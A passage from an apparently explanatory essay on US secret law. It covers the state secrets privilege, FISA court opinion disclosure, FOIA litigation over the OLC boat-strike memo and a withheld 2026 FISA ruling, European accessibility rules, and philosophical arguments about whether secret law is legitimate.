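Even a plaintiff who can show an injury may be denied the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information from a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a military plane crashed while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians who died asked for the accident report. The Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. A victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and contained little if anything about the secret equipment.

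The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity, came closest to overcoming the state secrets privilege in a case about Stellar Wind. In 2004 the government accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a classified document, which they took as proof that the NSA had intercepted their calls. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2007 that the document was a state secret and that the plaintiffs could not rely even on their memories of it. They rebuilt their case from public statements, and in 2010 Judge Vaughn Walker found that the government had wiretapped them illegally. He later awarded two of the lawyers about $20,000 each. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in 2012 because the part of FISA they relied on did not clearly allow people to sue the government itself for damages.

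Walker had reasoned that FISA displaced the privilege. The act allows a judge to examine surveillance records in private to decide whether the surveillance was lawful, so he thought Congress had chosen private review over dismissal. That was a sensible way to protect secrets while still ruling on the law. But in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), a case about an FBI informant in California mosques, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this part of FISA does not displace the privilege.

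The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's searches of traffic on the cables that carry international internet communications. Using public evidence, it argued that it had so much traffic, spread so widely, that the NSA must have copied some of it. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, an appeals court based in Virginia, agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue, but dismissed the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the surveillance worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

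The government's worry was reasonable, since a trial about a surveillance system would probably have exposed details that help people evade it. The meaning of a statute is not such a detail, but judges in the United States normally interpret a law only while deciding a dispute between particular parties, so when the facts of the dispute are secret, the legal question also goes unanswered.

### The claim to a right to read the opinions

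Another approach was to ask the FISA court to publish its opinions. In June 2013, a week after the Verizon leak, the ACLU and a Yale Law School clinic requested its rulings on Section 215. Later motions covered opinions on other bulk collection, and then every opinion from September 11, 2001, to June 2015 that contained a novel or significant interpretation of law. The ACLU listed some subjects that these opinions appeared to address, including the government's use of malware and its efforts to make technology companies weaken their encryption.

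The ACLU's claim rested on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has held that the public has a right to attend criminal trials, and judges decide whether the right covers other kinds of proceedings by asking whether they have traditionally been open and whether openness helps them work properly. The answer to the historical question depends on whether judges look at the FISA court alone or at American courts in general. The FISA court has worked in secret since 1978, but American courts have published their interpretations of statutes since the country's founding. The broader comparison is better here, because the ACLU was asking to read legal reasoning, with genuine secrets redacted, not to attend hearings about targets.

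The first motion partly succeeded. In September 2013 the court told the government to review several opinions for declassification. After years of argument about whether the ACLU had standing to bring the constitutional claim, the FISA court rejected it in February 2020, ruling that the public had no First Amendment right to the court's opinions because it was a specialized court dealing with national security. Two months later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that neither court had jurisdiction even to consider such requests.

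The ACLU took the question to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it on 1 November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, arguing that the matter was important enough for the Court to hear. He pointed out that the government claimed not even the Supreme Court could review the rulings, which would leave no court able to decide whether the right existed.

### Freedom-of-information suits

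Anyone can sue an agency that refuses their FOIA request, so a FOIA request avoids the problem of standing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, for example, sued in 2026 for a FISA court opinion. But the act has exemptions, and three matter most for secret interpretations. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as intelligence sources and methods. Exemption 5 covers internal documents that the government could refuse to hand over in an ordinary lawsuit, including confidential legal advice and deliberations before a decision. Judges can read a disputed document in private, but on classification they usually accept an official's sworn explanation if it is logical and plausible.

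The working law doctrine, which comes from *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), limits Exemption 5. The retailer Sears wanted memos in which the National Labor Relations Board's legal staff had told regional offices whether to file complaints against employers and unions. The Supreme Court held that the board had to release memos directing an office not to file, because they ended the matter and were therefore final decisions. Memos directing an office to file could stay confidential, because the case still had to go before the board. The court reasoned that the public has little need to see advice that officials might reject, but a strong interest in the reasons for what an agency does. It added that an agency loses the exemption for an internal memo if it expressly adopts the memo, or incorporates it by reference, in a final decision.

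OLC opinions are hard to place in this scheme. They bind agencies by custom, but an agency still has to decide whether to carry out a program that OLC advises is lawful.

The D.C. Circuit relied on this difference in January 2014. The Justice Department's inspector general had criticized the FBI for obtaining phone records improperly. The FBI then argued that it could get some records from companies without legal process, even when there was no emergency, and OLC agreed in January 2010. The EFF sued for the opinion, which interpreted a public privacy statute. The court ruled that OLC had no authority to set FBI policy, so its opinion was not the FBI's working law unless the FBI adopted it. The FBI had said it was not relying on the opinion, which stayed secret.

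The ruling makes sense if nobody acts on an opinion. But the court treated an agency's working law as a matter of policy, although OLC had settled what the statute allowed. An agency could later start using the opinion without announcing it, and the public would have no way to know.

Three months later the Second Circuit ordered the release of a July 2010 OLC memo, which advised that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen whom officials considered an al-Qaeda leader. A drone strike killed him in September 2011. *The New York Times* and the ACLU sued for the legal reasoning. A district judge ruled against them in January 2013, although she called her own position "Alice-in-Wonderland".

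Officials had already assured the public in speeches that such killings were lawful when John Brennan, the nominee to lead the CIA, told senators in February 2013 that OLC's advice "establishes the legal boundaries within which we can operate". That month the government also released a white paper with much the same legal analysis as the memo. In April 2014 the Second Circuit held that the government had waived secrecy for the memo's legal analysis by relying on it in public. The court published the memo in June, with intelligence and operational details redacted.

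The two rulings give officials a reason to say little. The FBI disclaimed its opinion and kept it secret, but the government had to release its drone memo after officials defended the program in detail. The memo's release did not lead to a ruling on whether the strike was lawful. A federal judge had dismissed a suit by al-Awlaki's father earlier that April.

### The boat-strike memo

The most important current test of these rules, *ACLU v. Department of Justice*, concerns a military campaign rather than surveillance. On 25 July 2025, President Donald Trump directed the Defense Department to use force against "foreign criminal groups" that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats on 5 August, and the first took place on 2 September. OLC's memo on the campaign is dated 5 September, three days after the first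 strike. The campaign had killed 234 people by late September 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026).

According to press reports, OLC concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that people who carry out the strikes are immune from prosecution. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025) reported a further theory, that the targets are the drugs, not the people on board. The Justice Department has stated similar conclusions in public. Courthouse News Service quoted the plaintiffs' complaint, which cites the department's statement that the strikes followed the laws of war and that personnel "are not subject to prosecution for following lawful orders".

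The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another legal advocacy group, requested the memo in October 2025. In November the administration let members of Congress and their staffs read it. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* quotes an unnamed senator who thought the memo was "broad enough to authorize just about anything". The two groups sued in December.

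### The government's reasons for withholding it

The government withheld the memo under all three exemptions, but by May 2026 its lawyers were arguing that Exemptions 1 and 3 protected only the portions containing classified facts and intelligence sources and methods. The government kept the rest of the legal analysis secret because it was confidential advice, not because officials said publishing it would endanger national security.

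Watzel (2026), in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, explained why OLC wanted that advice to stay confidential. He supervises the office's responses to FOIA requests. He argued that:

- officials discuss difficult legal questions less candidly if they expect publication
- OLC needs its clients to share sensitive facts, and they will do so only if they trust it to keep them private
- a president must be able to explore every option, including controversial ones, without revealing the advice he received
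- officials who fear disclosure may ask for less detailed oral advice, or avoid asking OLC at all
- if explaining a decision publicly meant losing the privilege, the government would explain less

The risk that lawyers will give advice orally deserves the most weight. Goldsmith and Philbin could find the flaws in the Stellar Wind opinions only because Yoo had written them down. The last argument also has some force after the drone case, but OLC publishes many significant opinions, and its clients keep asking for advice. Just Security, a national security law journal, noted that the administration released OLC's memo on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, almost immediately. This shows that the government can publish its legal reasoning about a military operation when it wants to, but because the release was voluntary, it does not prove that forced disclosure would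 be harmless.

The government also denied that the memo was working law. Clayton and Aronoff (2026) argued in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that OLC had no authority to order military action and that legal advice was only one input into the President's decision. They relied on the D.C. Circuit's ruling about the FBI. They conceded that OLC had finished the memo after the President's decision, but said it recorded advice OLC had given at a meeting several weeks earlier.

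General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the plaintiffs useful evidence when he told senators in April 2026 that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion and those legal boundaries". Clayton and Aronoff (2026), in *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Government's Motion*, answered that Caine had not named the memo, that he was responding to a senator's question, and that following a lawyer's advice is different from adopting the lawyer's reasoning. They argued that officials would have less reason to seek legal advice if merely following it ended the privilege.

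They were right that following legal advice should not usually make that advice public. But the boat-strike memo seems to have done more than inform one decision. By Watzel's own account, it also included advice on how to carry out the campaign if the President ordered it. After he did, commanders needed legal limits to apply to each boat, and Caine's testimony suggests that they took those limits from OLC.

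### The rulings of September and October 2026

Paul Engelmayer, a federal district judge in Manhattan, ruled on 30 September that the memo was working law. He found that the Defense Department had treated it "as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". He added that other parts of the administration, including the White House, had presented it in a similar way (Klasfeld 2026, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*). The government therefore could not withhold the memo as lawyers' advice or as part of its deliberations.

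That did not settle the case, because the government had also claimed the presidential communications privilege. This privilege protects advice that the President or his close advisers request in order to make a decision, and it can cover a whole document, even a final one. The government argued that the working law doctrine therefore could not overcome the privilege. At a hearing in June 2026, when the government's lawyers invoked executive privilege, Engelmayer asked, "Wouldn't that be true of any OLC memo?", according to Common Dreams. The concern is real because a White House that routinely requested OLC's advice through its own lawyers could use this privilege to withhold a great deal of binding law.

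Engelmayer accepted that the privilege had covered the memo when OLC wrote it. But he held that the government could lose the privilege by sharing the memo outside the President's circle of advisers for a purpose other than advising him. The plaintiffs relied on a 2013 case in which a judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely. The government replied that the directive was unclassified and had never been confidential, whereas only four paper copies of the boat-strike memo existed. The Defense Department kept its single copy in a safe and showed it only to some senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers.

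This description did not satisfy Engelmayer. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported his reasoning that a commander does not become a presidential adviser by needing to know the legal limits of his authority. He also recognized that a commander could follow the memo without seeing it if somebody had passed on its main conclusions. He ordered the government to give him the memo and a sworn list of who had had access to it, when and why. The government could file the names under seal.

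The government gave Judge Engelmayer the memo but asked him to withdraw the order for a list of who had read it. It argued that sharing a document within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that making it give a judge the list would violate the separation of powers. Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, refused on 27 October and called each argument "baseless". He wrote that if the government's account of its strict controls was true, the list would give it a "straightforward path to victory".

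Engelmayer's approach is better than a privilege that officials can never lose, but it gives officials a reason to keep binding legal advice away from people who might notice its mistakes. The government is most likely to keep the memo secret if it can show that very few people have read it and that everybody else learned only the conclusions. The White House circulated Yoo's surveillance opinions in much the same way, so the NSA's lawyers could not check them.

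On 10 November the government filed another brief and a second declaration from Watzel. Ten days later the ACLU responded that these filings only reinforced its view that the privilege did not apply (Kalmbacher 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). Engelmayer does not appear to have ruled on the question by early December.

If the ACLU wins, the public will probably get the legal analysis with the classified facts redacted. Engelmayer still won't have ruled on whether OLC's analysis is correct, because a FOIA suit concerns only access to the document. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights have brought a separate case for the families of two Trinidadian men killed in a strike, and that court would first have to agree to hear their claims.

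## Duties to publish, and proposals to limit secret law

Since 2015 the law has required the executive branch to publish the FISA court's significant opinions, or at least summarize them. Before that, the public depended on leaks, lawsuits and voluntary disclosures by officials. Congress has never imposed a similar requirement for OLC's opinions.

### The duty and its deadline

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the bulk collection of phone records, also told the Director of National Intelligence to review certain opinions for declassification. The duty covers every opinion of the FISA court or its appeals court that contains a significant interpretation of any law. According to the U.S. Code, the director consults the Attorney General and then has three ways to comply:

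- publish the whole opinion
- publish it with redactions
- waive publication, if secrecy is necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods, and publish an unclassified summary by the Attorney General instead

The summary must explain the interpretation and, as far as security allows, the context in which the issue arose. The public should therefore learn what the court decided the law means, even when the opinion stays classified. The obvious weakness is that the Attorney General writes the summary while also representing the only party that normally appears before the court. The act does require him to state that the summary is not part of the court's opinion.

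The 2015 act set no deadline for the director's review. The current limit comes from section 7 of the April 2024 act that renewed Section 702 and broadened the definition of a service provider. It requires the director to finish a review "as soon as practicable, but not later than 180 days after" starting it. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) links the limit to a 2020 House bill, but that bill never became law.

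The 180 days therefore run from the start of the review, not from the date of the ruling, and the statute does not specify when a review has to start. An office could delay its own deadline by starting the review late. The statute sets no penalty for missing the deadline and gives nobody an express right to enforce it. A federal judge in California held that the EFF could not use the 2015 duty in its freedom-of-information suit. The judge did not decide whether the duty covers opinions from before 2015, which include the rulings on bulk collection.

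### How long publication has taken

The FISA court's yearly rulings on Section 702 give a rough measure of how the duty has worked:

| Date of ruling | Date of release | Days | Main problem the court addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2017 | 11 May 2017 | 15 | Improper NSA searches for Americans' messages |
| 18 October 2018 | 8 October 2019 | 355 | FBI records that did not show which searches were for Americans |
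| 21 April 2022 | 19 May 2023 | 393 | Improper FBI searches |
| 18 March 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 178 | An FBI search tool that nobody was counting or auditing |
| 17 March 2026 | Unpublished on 4 December 2026 | 262 so far | Similar tools at several agencies |

These are selected rulings, so they cannot establish an average. But the first row shows that the government can declassify a long opinion in about two weeks, and the next two show how slow it could be without a deadline. The deadline seems to have made a difference at first. ODNI, the director's office, dates the 2025 approval to 18 March and announced its release on 12 September (ODNI, 2025). That was two days before the deadline, even counting from the day of the ruling.

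The 2018 ruling also shows what the outside advisers, or amici, can contribute. Congress had just required the agencies to record each search term associated with an American. The FBI recorded its searches without marking which were for Americans, and the government argued that this was enough. The amici argued that it was not. Judge James Boasberg agreed with them, and the appeals court upheld him on that point in July 2019.

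The court's presiding judges must keep a list of at least five people who can serve as amici. Under the U.S. Code, an amicus can ask the court to appoint others to help, and can see whatever precedents and filings the court considers relevant to the assignment. In the yearly Section 702 review, a judge need not appoint an amicus if doing so is likely to cause undue delay. If the judge appoints one, the 2024 act gives the court at most 60 days to rule, barring extraordinary circumstances, which leaves a newcomer little time to learn how a surveillance system works.

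### The ruling of 17 March 2026

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the official estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. Analysts can search Section 702 data for Americans' messages without a warrant. A 2024 law limits the FBI's searches. Agents must record the reason for a search for information about an American and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the searches.

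These limits apply only if an agent's action counts as a search. In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a tool, called a "participants filter", that avoided the limits. An agent could start from a foreign target, pick out a person in contact with that target, and read their messages. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that agents could use the tool to look through Section 702 data without recording a reason or getting approval, and that the FBI did not count those searches. The department told the FISA court that the FBI had switched the tool off in early 2025.

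The ruling of March 2026 approved another year of collection but objected to similar tools. The public knows about it mainly from *The New York Times*, which described it on 9 April. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relayed that the judge had found that using a filter to narrow collected data to an American's messages is itself a search for that American, so the usual limits apply. The judge had also ordered the agencies to redesign the tools. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, said the NSA and the CIA were using such tools too.

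This makes the case different from the phone-records program, where the court secretly accepted a broad reading of a public law. Here the agencies seem to have adopted a narrow reading of "search" for themselves, and the court secretly rejected it. The public could not have learned of either reading from the statute. The reported holding is also the more natural one. If an analyst tells a computer to show only the messages of one named American, that should count as a search even if the software labels it a filter.

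The definition also affects the evidence that officials use to defend the program. FBI figures show searches for Americans falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The Brennan Center argued that the recent counts are incomplete because they leave out searches made with the filters, and that the compliance rates are unreliable because nobody audited those uncounted searches in 2024. The decline may still be real, because Congress and the court had pressed the FBI to search less, but outsiders cannot tell how large it is. The warrant requirement that the center favors would depend on the same definition, because an agency that could secretly decide that a filter is not a search would not need a warrant to use one.

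### Seven months of requests

The Justice Department gave Congress the classified ruling in April, while legislators debated whether to renew Section 702. Wyden (2026) told his colleagues on 13 April that the court had found "major compliance problems". The department appealed, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that month, citing the *Times*.

On 30 April the Senate was considering a short extension, and Wyden wanted a shorter one than his colleagues did. According to The Intercept (2026), he instead secured an agreement from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, to ask the executive branch to release the ruling. In their letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), they wrote that they expected publication within 15 days, so that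 the ruling could inform the debate. The American Prospect (2026) noted in May that the meaning of press accounts of the ruling was still unclear because nobody outside the government could read the ruling itself.

The administration missed the 15 May deadline, as Wyden complained in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told senators that the ruling described "serious abuses" and that he had left a classified letter about it in the Senate's secure office. Senator Dick Durbin, who had read the ruling, told colleagues that month that it would change their view of FISA and of Americans' rights.

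Congress did not agree on a renewal, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Lawmakers disagreed about the effect of the lapse, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The Congressional Research Service explained that existing orders to companies remained enforceable and that the companies were still protected from lawsuits. The FISA court had taken a similar view in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired. Once the March approval runs out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it collects in the United States.

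On 6 June, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would raise the same question as Yoo's 2001 memo, whether a president can authorize surveillance that FISA does not allow, and OLC would probably be the first to answer it.

In July a senator asked Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, in writing whether he would declassify the ruling by the 180-day deadline. He answered "Yes." Jay Clayton, who was about to become Director of National Intelligence, said only that the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" the ruling. *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) reported both answers, relaying an article in *Wired*.

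Critics cite a deadline of 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. The statute counts from the start of the review, so the government could argue that its deadline came later. But the government has promised in public documentation to conduct a review within 180 days of a ruling, and Cotton and Warner wrote on 30 April that the review was under way. If they were right, the statutory deadline was 27 October at the latest.

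The day before that, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They asked Clayton and Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. The White House, the director's office and the Justice Department did not answer *Wired*'s questions. In the Just Security article *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) also accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

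Apart from Clayton's remark, the government has offered almost no explanation. The appeal is a plausible reason, since the government published the 2018 ruling and the 2022 ruling on service providers only after the appeals court had decided each case. But both rulings predate the 180-day limit, which makes no exception for appeals. Officials may also fear that the opinion would reveal how their tools work. In that case they could redact those details, or use the waiver and publish a summary. A summary should be easy to write, because the administration has already described the main holding in unclassified talking points, which the *Times* used for its account. Nobody has reported that the government invoked the waiver.

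The delay helps officials who want Section 702 reauthorized without new limits. In March, intelligence agencies issued fact sheets that listed a 98.9 percent compliance rate for the FBI's searches for information about Americans but omitted the court's findings. This does not prove that anyone is withholding the ruling to avoid new limits, but it is why the senators wanted the ruling before a vote.

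### The lawsuit and the attempt to renew the law

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, requested the ruling on 7 October. The director's office agreed on 15 October to handle the request quickly. According to the complaint, quoted in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), EPIC asked for news on 30 October and again on 16 November, and got no reply. EPIC sued in the federal district court in Washington on 24 November.

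EPIC has an easier case than most people who request classified law. It can name the document, the court and the date, and Congress has declared that the public should normally get such opinions. But the suit rests on FOIA, so the government can still claim that all or part of the ruling is properly classified. The California decision, which does not bind a judge in Washington, suggests that the 180-day limit may not help EPIC much. The March approval expires on 17 March 2027. If the case is still going then, the ruling will have governed a full year of surveillance before anyone outside the government can read it.

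Congress may act sooner. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked it to restore Section 702, warning that delay would endanger lives. The government says the program contributes to more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing. On 12 November the EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, saying this would avoid a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. The ruling was still unpublished on 4 December.

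### What OLC publishes by choice

OLC has published selected opinions since 1977. In the 2004 *Principles*, former OLC lawyers urged the office to publish its written opinions promptly unless it had strong reasons not to. When choosing what to publish, OLC's lawyers consider an opinion's importance to other agencies, the likelihood that the question will come up again, and the opinion's historical importance. These criteria are sensible, but OLC applies them itself, and classified opinions remain unavailable to the public even when they meet them.

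Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, argued that FOIA already requires OLC to publish its formal opinions without waiting for a request. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in 2019 because the group had not shown that all of those opinions were the working law of an agency.

In 2023 OLC released further lists of its opinions. A list is useful because people filing FOIA requests must describe the records they want, which is hard to do if they don't know a memo exists. But no statute requires OLC to keep its lists complete, and a list as heavily redacted as the chart the Brennan Center obtained is of little use.

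### Telling the public that secret law exists

Rudesill proposed that the government announce publicly whenever it creates new secret law, even if it cannot disclose the content. Goitein proposed a public index of the legal authorities that the government withholds. Both proposals would address the worst feature of the phone-records case, that voters did not know there was an interpretation to ask about. An entry such as "interpretation of FISA, May 2006" would have revealed very little, though officials could object that a title or a date might alert an adversary.

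The 2026 case is a fair test of notice because the public learned of the ruling within a month, though from a newspaper and not from an official notice. Senators could then identify the ruling by its date when they demanded it, and EPIC could sue for it, but officials have not released it. Notice therefore seems necessary for the other remedies to work, but it does not force officials to do anything more.

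Goitein also wanted a much stricter standard for withholding law than for withholding facts, with several agencies sharing the decision. Under her proposal, the government would have to show that serious harm was very likely, not just that some damage could reasonably be expected. It probably could not justify withholding the holding that a filter counts as a search, since officials had already described it in unclassified talking points. It might be able to justify withholding details of the software. The agencies sharing the decision would need some independence, however. The Attorney General already has a say in releasing FISA court opinions, and his department is appealing this one.

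### Expiry dates and secret crimes

Rudesill proposed that secret law should expire after about four years unless the government renews it. That would have required a new decision on the phone-records program by May 2010, three years before Snowden's leak. Expiry helped in 2007, when a different judge rejected the broad reading of "facility" at renewal, but not with the phone-records orders, which FISA judges kept renewing without a written opinion on relevance. An expiry date is most useful when someone new has to review the legal reasoning, or when the government has to publish it as a condition of renewal.

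A four-year limit would not affect the March 2026 ruling, which approved surveillance for only one year. It would matter more for OLC, whose opinions normally have no end date.

Rudesill would also prohibit secret criminal law, so that the government could not punish people for breaking a rule they had no chance to read. Few people would disagree, but the ban would cover little of the secret law in this field, which mostly authorizes officials to act. Yoo's memos, for example, protected officials from prosecution under a public criminal statute and created no new crimes. The ban comes closest to applying to companies, because the FISA court can hold a service provider in contempt for disobeying an order, even if an ordinary reader would not think the provider fits the public definition.

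### What judges and Congress could do

Manes proposed that judges limit secret law through a clear-statement rule. Courts would assume that Congress had not allowed the executive branch to keep law secret unless a statute plainly permitted it. Judges already use such rules to protect other important interests, so they could adopt this one without new legislation.

Congress has plainly permitted the government to redact a FISA court opinion or replace it with a summary, but it has not plainly permitted the government to withhold both. In EPIC's case, a judge who applied Manes's rule could therefore order the government to publish at least a summary of the legal holding, without second-guessing officials about sources and methods. However, the rules on standing and state secrets keep most such questions from reaching a judge.

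Other proposals concern what OLC tells Congress. Since 2010, the intelligence agencies have had to inform the intelligence committees of the legal basis for their activities, but the committees are not entitled to the OLC opinion itself. Senator Russ Feingold's OLC Reporting Act of 2008 would have required the Attorney General to report certain opinions to Congress, including opinions that a statute was unconstitutional, that it had to be read narrowly to avoid a conflict with the President's powers, or that a later statute had displaced it. Yoo's reading of FISA falls into the second category, and Goldsmith's replacement opinion, which relied on the authorization of force, comes close to the third.

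The bill did not pass. Later bills, including one that Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced in 2020, would have gone further by requiring OLC to publish its opinions, with exceptions. The objection to such a requirement is the one Watzel made in the boat-strike case, that officials who expect publication will ask for advice orally or not at all. Feingold's approach largely avoids this problem because it covers only opinions that conclude a statute does not bind the executive branch, and Congress has an especially good claim to know about those.

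Neither kind of bill would have changed much in 2026. The agencies seem to have come up with the secret interpretation of "search", and the FISA court rejected it. Congress had the court's ruling in April, but senators who had read it could not quote it to persuade voters.

The 2024 limit carries no consequence if the government misses it. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 22 other organizations proposed one in October when they urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 while the administration withholds the ruling. Congress could make that permanent with a law that ends an approval under Section 702 if the government has published neither the opinion nor a summary within 180 days of the ruling. The executive branch would call this reckless because a missed deadline could shut down a program it considers vital, but the government could avoid the shutdown by publishing a summary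 of a few pages.

### The European rule

In Europe, a surveillance program can be unlawful because the rules for it are secret. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights has long held that this requires a basis in domestic law that is accessible, meaning that people can find out what the law is, and foreseeable, meaning that the law gives them an adequate idea of when officials may use their powers. Foreseeability does not require a government to warn a suspect before tapping his phone.

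In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because English law on intercepting calls was too unclear. In *Liberty v. United Kingdom* (2008), it found another because Britain had not published enough about how officials selected, examined and stored the international communications they intercepted. The government had argued that publication would damage its intelligence work. The court noted that Germany had published similar rules and that Britain had since published some of its own.

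Britain's bulk data directions resembled the American phone-records program. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give telephone companies directions "of a general character" in the interests of national security. The minister could keep a direction from Parliament, and forbid the company to disclose it, if publicity would harm national security. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ used Section 94 to collect communications data in bulk from 2001, as did the security service MI5 from 2005. The text of Section 94 was public, but a reader would have been unlikely to guess this use. The government admitted the collection on 4 November 2015, when Home Secretary Theresa May presented a bill to put such powers into a new statute.

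The campaign group Privacy International had already sued in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that the collection had violated Article 8 until the day of May's announcement, because the public could not have foreseen it and oversight had been inadequate. It found that the system complied after that day.

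The same challenge led the tribunal to hold in 2018 that many of the older directions to companies were unlawful, because the Foreign Secretary had worded them so broadly that GCHQ, not the minister, decided which data to demand. As with Stellar Wind, people outside the original circle found the defect when they examined the documents.

The tribunal can reach such questions because it often rules on assumed facts. The two sides argue in open court about whether a program would be lawful if it worked as the complainant alleges, and the government neither confirms nor denies that it does. American judges dismissed the cases of Amnesty International and Wikimedia partly because US courts had no such procedure. The United States could not easily copy it, because the Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, but the British practice shows that a judge can interpret a surveillance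 law in public without revealing whom the government is watching.

The European standard allows a good deal of secrecy. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010), the court accepted that a government need not publish every detail of its procedures if the public rules are clear enough and independent bodies supervise their use. Under that approach, the American government could probably keep the design of its filters secret. It would have more trouble defending an unpublished rule that using the filters was not a search, because that rule determined whether the published safeguards applied.

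The remedy is also modest, because a government can often fix the violation by disclosing what it has been doing. Britain kept collecting the data after 2015, and Parliament openly authorized bulk collection the following year. But the rule makes secrecy itself a legal violation, so a U.S. court applying a similar rule could have held the phone-records program unlawful from May 2006 until at least the summer of 2013 without deciding what "relevant" means.

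## Whether secret law can be legitimate

The European requirement that people be able to find out what the law is has a long philosophical history. Thomas Aquinas held that a law does not bind until the ruler has announced it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who keeps his rules secret has failed to make law at all. Fuller knew that hardly anyone reads statutes, but as Goitein recounts, he thought publication worthwhile even if "only one man in a hundred" looked, because it lets the public criticize the rules and notice when officials ignore them.

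Taken literally, Fuller's claim does not fit the FISA court. The court's classified orders bound the NSA, and in 2009 Judge Walton could hold the agency to them. Manes, like Goitein, therefore counts binding rules as law whether or not they are public, and points out that requiring publicity would settle the dispute by definition. In a passage quoted by the blog post *On Secret Law*, Rudesill instead argues that law becomes "mere fact" when its makers share it with nobody, not even other agencies, because they can change it whenever they like. By that standard, the FISA court's orders still worked as law, but Yoo's surveillance memos barely did, because the White House kept them even from the NSA's lawyers.

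Fuller's claim is more convincing as an account of what makes law legitimate, and he allowed exceptions. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* quotes his example of a legislature that funds research into a new weapon and has to hide the details, which he called a "grim necessity". That example does little to excuse the secret reading of Section 215, because a weapons budget only governs what officials may spend, while the secret reading changed what the government could take from nearly everybody.

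### Secret law and obscure law

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in 2009 that secret law undermines a government's right to rule. In his view, governing by law separates a government's authority from "mere thuggish control", and a government that hides the law gives up its claim to authority. He later described OLC's interrogation opinions as "functional amendments" to laws Congress had enacted (quoted in Nelson 2016, *The Depiction of Unwritten Law*). Voters could not object to the amendments because they did not know about them.

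The campaign over Section 215 shows how secret law can undermine self-government by leading people to use their democratic rights on the wrong problem. Before the renewals of 2010 and 2011, civil liberties groups lobbied hard to change the provision. According to Manes, they mostly worried that the FBI would use it to find out what people read, and the press called it the "library records" provision. After the leak, Lee Tien, a lawyer at the EFF, said that someone might uncharitably think the groups had lacked imagination.

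The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks such objections expect too much of ordinary law. In *Logically Private Laws* (2018), he wrote that he obeys the law although he could not recite a single law of his country. He argued that if most people don't know most laws, public knowledge cannot be what makes something a law.

*Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson 2019), a reply to Kutz, answers this by distinguishing secret law from obscure law. Obscure law has received little publicity, which is not necessarily a problem. Only accountants may read a tax regulation, for example, but anyone affected can look it up or hire an accountant. The phone-records ruling was secret because people could not have found it however hard they looked. Nelson argues that obscurity becomes objectionable secrecy when it defeats citizens' evident interest in information they need. The 2024 definition of a service provider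 is a borderline case, because anyone could read its words but the narrow purpose that officials claimed for it was classified.

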